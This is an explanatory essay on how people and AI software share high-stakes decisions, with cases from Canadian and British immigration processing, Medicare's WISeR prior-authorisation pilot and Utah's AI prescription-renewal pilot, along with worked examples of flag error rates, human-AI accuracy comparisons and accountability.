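# Accountability and Transparency When People and AI Decide Together: Visas, Medical Treatment and Other High-Stakes Decisions

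## How people and software share a decision

In a hybrid decision system, software and a person both shape a decision about someone. Immigration offices use such systems on visa and asylum applications, and health insurers use them to decide which treatments to pay for. Usually the software does the repetitive work, such as sorting or condensing files, and a person signs the result. Canada's immigration department has sorted visa applications this way since 2018. In Britain, software now summarises the interviews of people who claim asylum. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June that the United States plans an AI-driven overhaul of its visa processing, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026).

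Sharing a decision between people and software is appealing because software is fast, people notice circumstances that no rule anticipated, and someone who signs a decision can answer for it. The law often encourages this too. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect people. But *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, found that human intervention sometimes makes an automated system's results worse, because people follow the software blindly (automation bias) or reject it on principle.

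### A visa application from filing to outcome

A visitor who wants to stay longer in Canada applies for a document called a visitor record. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, by the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes how a tool and an officer handle the application. The tool first sorts it by complexity. If the tool classes it as complex, an officer reviews all of it by hand. If the tool classes it as routine, the tool approves the applicant's eligibility, meaning that she meets the programme's requirements. An officer then runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. Officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and machine learning derived others from past files.

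Other tools organize the queue. One groups study permit applications by the expertise needed to review them. For example, it classes an application as less complex if the applicant is under 21, has complete documents and has nothing adverse on record. The software also attaches notes from the department's case system, so officers have less searching to do.

Software can also score or flag an application. Since 2023 the department has run a tool that looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse, then uses them to pick new applications for extra verification. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the deciding officers do not see the tool's output directly, which guards against an officer refusing a file simply because software flagged it. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for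 the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, describes a blunter tool at the British Home Office that marks suspected sham marriages with a red or green light.

In British asylum casework, the Home Office has two tools that work on the content of the file, both running on the language model GPT-4o. One summarises the transcript of the asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country by finding and summarising official policy notes. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that in a pilot, the search tool saved caseworkers about 37 minutes a case, roughly 25 of them while they were writing the decision. The software therefore contributed to the reasons for the decision, even though a caseworker wrote them.

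In the Canadian process, only officers may refuse an application, and no tool may recommend refusal. The department now encloses the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter, as IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) describes. The briefing note bars generative AI from supporting decisions on applications, but it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. These statements are hard to reconcile because the note doesn't make clear what the summaries cover.

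### A request for treatment

In medicine, software can advise a doctor who is still choosing a treatment or one who has already chosen. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The software then suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or may not have known about the diabetes and change it.

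Whether to pay for treatment is a separate decision. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers more than a dozen procedures that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The doctor sends the patient's notes, test results and treatment history to a private technology company, which uses software to compare the request with Medicare's coverage rules. If the doctor skips this step, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

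The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, wants automatic approval "wherever possible", but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The company normally has three days to answer a request, or two when delay could seriously endanger the patient. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and can ask to discuss the case with another clinician. If the doctor goes ahead with the treatment and Medicare denies the claim, both the doctor and the patient can appeal.

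Canada and Medicare both allow software to approve a case, at least in part, on its own, but require a person for any refusal. This protects against wrongful refusal, the error that hurts applicants most visibly. It does not cover what the software did to the file before the person opened it.

### Where the person stands

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely for many ways of sharing decisions with software. Strictly, it means that a person must act before a decision takes effect. In another arrangement, a person monitors the system's overall results and can change or stop it, but does not handle individual cases. The software may also decide ordinary cases itself and refer only exceptions to a person, which computer scientists call deferral.

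A single Canadian application can involve all of these. An officer must make the final decision on the visitor record, so that step has a human in the loop. On eligibility, officers see only the files that the tool does not class as routine. Other staff check from outside whether the tool's results still match those of full human review. It is therefore better to ask how humans are involved in each step than whether "the system" has a human in the loop.

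ETIAS, the travel authorisation that the EU plans to require of visa-exempt visitors such as Britons and Americans, would involve officials mainly when automated checks flag an application. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the EU regulation, defines the screening rules as a profiling algorithm that compares each application with indicators of security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. If none of the automated checks finds a match, the system would issue the authorisation. If one does, the file would go to a national office, whose staff must assess the case individually. ETIAS is not yet running. The EU postponed its launch indefinitely in August, according to *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026), and there was still no date when Rowland (2026) reported on it in *ETIAS* in October.

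Technical research classifies these designs slightly differently. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), illustrates three designs with the example of a dermatologist looking for melanoma, a skin cancer. Under "human oversight", she sees the image and the machine's prediction and accepts or rejects it. Under "learning to abstain", a further component sends each image either to the machine or to her, and whichever receives it decides alone. Under "learning together", the machine shows her its reasoning, she corrects it, and they repeat this until she stops. Learning together sounds the most attractive but has the least research behind it. The survey selected 15 papers on it, compared with 100 on learning to abstain.

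These diagrams don't show who is really in charge. Natarajan and colleagues would reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the machine makes the decision with human input. They would call the steroid example "AI in the loop", since the physician could treat the patient without any software. This test is useful but hard to apply to an office that has cut its staff because it relies on the software. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask more practical questions about the person's options, data, time and liability. Someone with an "approve" button, forty seconds and no access to the file is formally in the loop but cannot meaningfully review the decision.

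### How sorting and summarising can settle the result

A tool that sorts applications can affect who is refused, even if it never refuses anyone itself. Officials often describe sorting and summarising as clerical help that doesn't affect the decision, and sometimes they are right. But suppose two applicants have the same weak bank statement. The tool classes one application as routine and approves eligibility, so the officer who handles the final stage has no particular reason to reopen the question. The other application goes to full review, where an officer reads the bank statement and refuses the application.

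*Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a Meurrens on Immigration blog post about IRCC's early models, suggests that an officer who knows which tier a file came from "might be implicitly swayed" when reviewing it, though this is a guess rather than a finding. IRCC takes the risk seriously enough to train officers that a missing automatic approval is no ground for refusal, and it expects them to approve most of the non-routine visitor record applications.

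Summaries raise a harder problem because they put new text in place of the original. An asylum applicant might mention on page 31 of her interview transcript that police came to her mother's house after she fled, and the summary might leave this out. A caseworker who reads the summary first, then skims the transcript with that outline in mind, could find her claim of continuing danger vague. The omission would weaken her case even though nobody had recommended refusal. In a March 2026 opinion for Open Rights Group, lawyers stressed that both Home Office tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than merely indexing the sources, according to EIN, a British immigration law site.

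In the Home Office pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so caseworkers had to search the transcript to check a sentence. Caseworkers who used the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and a sample of finished decisions showed no clear change in quality. That is mildly reassuring, but the pilot was small and caseworkers logged their own times. Interviewed caseworkers also felt that the summaries had not influenced them, but this is weak evidence because a reader cannot easily notice a missing fact.

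The specialists' check has since shrunk. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July, and that the error rate in these samples was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its descriptions should be read with some caution, but its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom of information replies.

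Delays can also decide outcomes, because a late approval can seem much like a denial to a patient in pain. Washington State hospitals told their association in April that WISeR approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they once completed in about two weeks.

### Who has to answer, and to whom

People often use "accountability" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this use, accountability as a virtue of good officials, from accountability as a mechanism that either exists or does not. The mechanism is more useful here. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, regulator, auditor or parliament. The exchange mostly happens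 after the event, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, so it depends on what people can still find out by then.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors in the first three months of the WISeR pilot. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes. When the Ohio contractor missed the deadline for its online portal, CMS demanded a plan and threatened to withhold payment. These exchanges include all of Bovens's elements: an account, a judgement and a possible penalty. The letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care.

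Transparency is the availability of information about whether, how and how well a system is used. It can exist without accountability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the WISeR records, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced the release of about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. Anyone can now read these records, but reading them doesn't give a person the power to fine a contractor. It may prompt a body that has that power to act.

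Explainability is narrower still and concerns whether someone can tell what produced a particular output. A system can be explainable without being transparent. In Canada, IRCC's sorting tools follow if-then rules that its staff can read and understand, but the department keeps those rules secret to prevent fraud, so their explainability doesn't help applicants. Even if an applicant could see the rule applied to her, it alone would not tell her why refusal was correct. The officer has to explain what justifies the decision under immigration law.

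Who needs to know what depends on the part each one plays. The British asylum tools give a reasonably clear cast:

| Party | In British asylum casework | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which supplies the software | The suppliers of the language model | What the tool is for, and how it fails in live use |
| Deployer, which uses it to make decisions | The Home Office | Error rates on its own cases, and what caseworkers do with the output |
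| Reviewer, who considers the output and decides | The caseworker | What is in the original file, and how often such output is wrong |
| Affected person | The asylum applicant | That software played a part, which facts counted, and how to object |
| Outside forum | A tribunal, court or inspector | What the software produced, and what the reviewer saw and did |

In this case the affected person's row has the fewest entries. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell applicants when software has summarised their interview, and applicants who do not know about the summary cannot correct it.

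Real arrangements can fit more than one row. A WISeR contractor supplies the software, runs it and provides the reviewing clinician, and it receives a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. CMS audits the contractors, can cut their pay for inaccurate decisions, and pays nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. But CMS also designed the scheme, so it is both the forum to which the contractors answer and an actor that must answer to others. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR in effect transfers authority over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first.

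### An invented visa office

Any reviewer who receives a flag, meaning a software output that recommends refusal or closer scrutiny, needs to know how often flags are wrong. The error rate is usually higher than people expect.

An imaginary visa office has 10,000 applications. Under the rules, it should refuse 1,000 and approve 9,000. The office's software flags 80% of the 1,000 and mistakenly flags 10% of the 9,000.

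| | Should refuse | Should grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,700 flags, 900 (53%) are false, so a flagged applicant is slightly more likely than not to deserve a visa.

This seems to clash with the tool's good record, but the percentages have different denominators. The 10% error rate is a share of all the applicants who qualify, and there are nine times as many of them as of the others. A small slice of a very large group outnumbers a large slice of a small one. What the officer wants is the share of flags that are right, and that depends on the base rate, the proportion of all applications that should end in refusal. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad applications that the software flags and *f* the share of good ones that it flags, then:

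share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, the share of flags that are correct is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If the same software screens a visa category where only 300 applications in 10,000 should end in refusal, it raises 240 correct flags and 970 false ones, so 80% of its flags are wrong. With these error rates, correct flags outnumber false ones only when more than one application in nine should end in refusal.

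Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The software classifies 8,900 of the 10,000 applications correctly, which makes it 89% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate.

The tool is still useful for choosing which applications to read. A flagged application is almost five times as likely to merit refusal as one drawn at random, and officers who read the 1,700 flagged files carefully could find 800 of the 1,000 applications that should be refused. The other 200 are among the unflagged files, and no officer will look for them if the office approves those files automatically. A flag alone is a poor basis for refusal, because slightly fewer than half of the flagged applications merit it.

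Officers who made no mistakes would override 900 flags, more than half of the total. If they override only 5%, or 85 files, the office refuses 815 people who should have had a visa, even if every override is correct. An officer signs each of those refusals.

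## Deciding whether a person should take part

The invented visa office shows that an officer's signature alone protects nobody. Whether a person should take part depends on what she is there to do. Advocates of human involvement expect her to catch errors, notice facts missing from the data, use discretion, hear the affected person and answer for the result. She may be able to do some of these jobs but not others. An officer who is good at spotting software errors might never speak to an applicant, and a doctor who listens well might be a poor judge of when the software is wrong.

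### What a person might add

The most common argument for having a person review the software's answers is that she will catch errors. This is also the easiest argument to test, because it is a claim about results. To improve results, the reviewer has to correct more wrong answers than she introduces by overriding right ones. She is most likely to do this if she and the software make different kinds of mistakes, since her review adds nothing when both miss the same faint shadow on a scan.

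A person has a clearer advantage when the data leave something out. For *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) spoke to Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board. Smith worries about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. If nobody has recorded the ulcer, neither software nor a doctor reading the same record can take it into account. This is therefore a good argument for involving a person who can examine the patient, telephone her or ask for more documents, but a weak one for adding a reviewer who sees only what the software saw.

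The argument from discretion does not depend on people being more accurate than software. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Predictive software generalises, since it scores an applicant by what happened to similar people. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes makes a related point about courts, where the law has traditionally drawn its authority from close attention to the individual, while predictive algorithms draw theirs from patterns in populations. Suppose visitors with few savings and no return ticket overstay more often than others. An applicant who fits that description because she is flying out to donate a kidney to her brother deserves a decision about her own trip,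 even if the pattern holds for everyone else.

Officers generalise too. An experienced officer who has seen many thin bank statements may decide before reading the rest of the application. Language models can also take account of the contents of an unusual letter, which a simple scoring tool cannot. So the argument for involving a person is partly that someone must have the authority to say that the usual rule should not apply. This authority matters a great deal where the law allows humanitarian exceptions, but very little where a rule determines the outcome.

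Many people also want another person to hear them out, whatever the result. This is a reason to let them speak to someone, which is different from having someone sign every file. A caseworker who decides an asylum claim from a summary has not really heard the applicant. A clinic could let software handle most requests and still let any patient who asks speak to a doctor.

Lastly, a person can answer for a decision by explaining it, apologising for it or losing her licence over it. But the EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention without saying how to judge the quality of the review, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out. A reviewer can also take the blame for a system she had no power to change. The law can hold the organisation liable whether or not a person reviews the decision.

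### The case against the human decider

People who decide alone often reach very different decisions in similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of winning before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

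Tiredness also affects decisions. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014) studied about 22,000 primary care visits for respiratory infections and found that the odds of a patient leaving with an antibiotic were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Prejudice affects decisions too. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) found that about half of the white medical students and junior doctors surveyed held at least one false belief about biological differences between black and white people. Those who held such beliefs rated a black patient's pain lower and chose less suitable treatment. Software that learns from such people's past decisions can pick up the same prejudice, so this evidence does not automatically favour machines.

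Involving a person also takes time. In Utah, all but five counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic, which has a commercial interest because it sells an alternative. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is worse off for the delay, even if the doctor is careful.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to have a human decide when the state acts on a person. Huq considers several grounds for this right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, and individual treatment, and concludes that none is sufficient. Human decisions often lack these qualities, and better-designed software could supply some of them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's alternative as a right to better decisions, whether people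 or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher about the existing right in EU law, arguing that it "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people's poor decisions don't show that machines would do better. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, they say, and a comparison that ignores these misses much of what the decision is about. This is a fair warning about what to measure, but it doesn't show that a tired human reviewer will consider what the software left out.

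Huq's conclusion counts against a right to human involvement in every decision, but it still allows for a person where the law calls for discretion or where human involvement demonstrably improves the results. This limited scope makes it easier to accept. Binns's argument is strong for a humanitarian visa and weak for a repeat prescription. An office can find out whether a person's involvement improves the results.

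### Two yardsticks

Suppose a hospital tests three arrangements on the same 1,000 cases. A doctor working alone makes 120 errors, the machine alone makes 80, and the doctor with the machine makes 100.

The doctor and machine together make 20 fewer errors than the doctor alone, but 20 more than the machine alone. Researchers call an improvement on the person "augmentation" and an improvement on the better of the two "synergy", so this pair achieves augmentation but not synergy. A supplier will naturally quote the comparison with the unaided doctor. If the law forbids the machine to decide alone, that comparison may be all the hospital needs. If the machine could decide alone, the hospital also needs to know how many errors the doctor's review adds.

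The pair can fall between its members in a simple way. Say that the doctor sees the machine's answer and may override it. She corrects 30 of its 80 wrong answers, but she also overrides 50 of its 920 right ones, which leaves 920 + 30 − 50 = 900 correct. More generally, let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *h* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair beats the machine only if:

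*mc* > (1 − *m*)*h*

If the machine is wrong 8% of the time, the doctor improves the results only if *c* is more than 11.5 times as large as *h*. This doctor corrects 37.5% of the wrong answers and spoils 5.4% of the right ones, so she is only about seven times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. She therefore makes the results worse, even though she is good at spotting errors. A more accurate machine would be harder for the same doctor to improve on. If it were right 98% of the time, *c* would have to be more than 49 times as large as *h*.

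In principle, though, choosing between the doctor's and the machine's answers could improve accuracy a lot. If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only about 10 of the 1,000 cases (0.12 × 0.08 is roughly 1%), and someone who always knew which of them to believe could be right 99% of the time. But if the doctor also got wrong every case that the machine got wrong, that person could be right at most 92% of the time.

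### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, a meta-analysis of 370 results from more than 100 experiments. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

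The average includes both gains and losses. Pairs did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

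That work mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October run included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pattern hardly changed. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 70% of people working alone, but only about 36% of attempts by whichever was better alone.

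Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so the evidence on synergy is much thinner than the total suggests. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular visa office or hospital. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but experiments that split the work may differ in other ways too. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. The update left out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to the Home Office's asylum summaries than to Canada's sorting rules.

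Trials with doctors have had similar results, though slightly better ones for the person and AI working together. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the margin of error ran from 9 points lower to about 7 points higher, so the trial does not show which was better.

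*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a way to improve how doctors and AI work together. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored an average of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant. The trial shows that a well-designed exchange with AI helps doctors, but it provides no evidence that doctors improve on the AI's performance alone.

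"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name in both trials, because a person had already questioned the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. In practice the software may have to do that work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested language models on written medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to assess those scenarios named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without the models. The participants were not clinicians, so the study does not measure what a doctor adds at the end, but it suggests that much of a doctor's value may lie in asking the right questions at the start.

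A large Swedish trial tested AI-supported mammogram reading among about 106,000 women attending breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Earlier interim results showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

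The trial is strong evidence because it took place in ordinary screening and followed the women afterwards. It is also an unusual argument for human involvement, since the better arrangement used less of it. But no group had its mammograms read by software alone, so the trial shows that people and software together do better than people alone, but not whether they do better than software alone.

### When nobody can check the answer

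All these percentages can be calculated only when there is a right answer to compare each judgement with, as there often is in diagnosis. A biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, and a tumour that appears between screenings may show that the radiologist missed something. The answer may come a year later, but it does not depend on the radiologist's opinion or the software's output.

With visitor visas, by contrast, an officer has to judge whether the applicant will leave when her permitted stay ends. If the officer refuses, nobody will ever find out whether she would have left, so an office can count, at least roughly, the visitors who overstay but not the refused applicants who would have gone home on time. A tool trained on such records can therefore learn from many of the wrongful grants but almost none of the wrongful refusals.

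Some decisions remain matters of judgment even when every fact is known. Two careful officers considering a humanitarian exception can agree on everything in the file and still weigh it differently. If one of them is scored "88% correct" on such cases, that only means she agreed with someone else 88% of the time. An office can use a panel's verdict or the result of an appeal as a substitute for a correct answer, but panel members share habits of judgment, and many refused applicants never appeal.

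So the medical evidence applies only partly to visa work, and best to tasks that someone can check, such as whether a summary includes the police visit on page 31 or whether a bank statement is genuine. Medicine also has decisions that can't be checked. Deciding whether to renew a prescription, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, so it is difficult to know when software is ready to do it alone.

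### Removing the doctor in Utah

Utah is testing this. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew an existing prescription, under a state scheme that temporarily waives certain rules for AI companies. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks her whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, allergies or changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician.

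The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), removes the doctor in phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

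In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the software may renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that software produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician. The company must log each step and report monthly, and the state can end the pilot at any time. The state also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, but patients keep their usual right to sue the company. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the safeguards meaningful.

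They are weaker against rare harm. If the software made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of no such mistake among the first 250 patients, and about a 29% chance of none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the review of every case promised in the agreement.

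The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In an April letter signed by 11 members, the board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the programme was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of phase one but not of phase three, because the pilot is meant to remove that review.

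The early figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This standard is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the other physician had doubts. Out of every 100 requests, a physician initially questioned six or seven renewals, and about two remained in dispute after the second review. The software declined to renew in the other 28, and the physicians thought it was too cautious in about nine of them.

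In most of these cases the second physician saw no need for more information, so some of the errors the first physician seemed to catch may just be ordinary disagreement between doctors, one of whom was more careful. The reviewers also worked from what the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss an ulcer it never asked about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should address this problem by requiring access to the patient's existing health record, and compares that with the information used in ordinary renewals.

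About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Officials have since taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and begun an independent review of the results.

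After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians approving every renewal, though the company had told Perrone in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new services include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state is bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

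A draft law that the state's AI office posted on 24 November would make such arrangements more permanent and sort the software into three named classes. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains the classes. "Assistive" software takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. "Directive" software acts under a written protocol, and a provider reviews what it did afterwards. "Integrated autonomous" software diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Doctronic would seem to move through all three classes, one per phase, though the patient using the chatbot might notice no difference.

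### Comparing the arrangements before choosing

An office choosing an arrangement should test the person alone, the software alone and the pair on the same cases. It should draw the cases at random from its own files, including those the software would approve without human review. Experts who have seen neither the software's answer nor the original decision should decide what the right answer was. If the office used its old decisions as the answer key, the officers who made them would get a perfect score. The staff in the test should have no more time per file than they get on an ordinary day. The office can run the test on closed files, so it puts no applicants at risk.

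Using the same cases shows which answers the reviewer corrected and which she spoiled. It also helps to use enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. The doctor in the hospital example corrected 30 answers and spoiled 50, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large only about 3% of the time. In a test of 200 cases, the same rates would give 6 corrected and 10 spoiled, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large nearly half the time.

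The office should then look past the totals. Suppose that a visa office gets the same overall scores as the hospital on 1,000 applications, of which 200 have unusual documents:

| | All errors | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Errors in 800 standard files | Errors in 200 unusual files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 120 | 70 | 50 | 96 | 24 |
| Software alone | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
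| Officer with software | 100 | 30 | 70 | 76 | 24 |

The software makes the fewest errors, but it wrongly refuses twice as many people as the pair does. Which is better depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful grant. If it is *w* times as bad, the weighted total of errors is 60*w* + 20 for the software and 30*w* + 70 for the pair, so the pair is better if *w* is above about 1.7. For asylum, where a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution, most people would put *w* far higher. For tourist visas, people might reasonably disagree, and the office should settle on a figure before it sees the results.

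The last two columns show who is affected by the errors. The software gets 5% of standard files and 20% of unusual ones wrong, and unusual documents may well come mostly from a few countries. An officer gets 12% of each type wrong. If the office let software decide the standard files and officers decide the unusual ones, it would make 64 errors, fewer than if it used any single arrangement for all files. Breaking the errors down by nationality, age, sex or language could reveal other groups for whom the best overall arrangement is the worst one.

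For decisions that can't be checked against a right answer, the office can give the same files to several officers and count how often they disagree, with and without the software. Officers might agree because the software is leading them all to the same mistake, so the office should also check the software's summaries against the originals for missing facts. The office may still want a person to decide, because the law leaves room for discretion or applicants deserve a hearing. It should then know how many errors and how much delay this adds, and give that person the time and powers to do the job.

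The office will need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because a reviewer who improved on the old version's decisions may make the new version's decisions worse.

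## Meeting the legal tests for human involvement

Many of the legal duties that come with an arrangement depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision. In the EU and Britain, an applicant refused by software alone has rights that she may not have if an officer properly considered her case. Two offices that use the same software and send the same refusal letters can therefore have different legal duties to applicants, depending on what their officers do before signing a refusal.

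For each step in the process, the office should establish what the software produces, how that output affects the applicant, and who could still change it before it takes effect. The office should also check whether the step uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, because stricter rules on automated decisions then apply. Some laws apply regardless of how much a person is involved, so the office also has to check whether those laws cover the software's purpose.

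### When a score is already the decision

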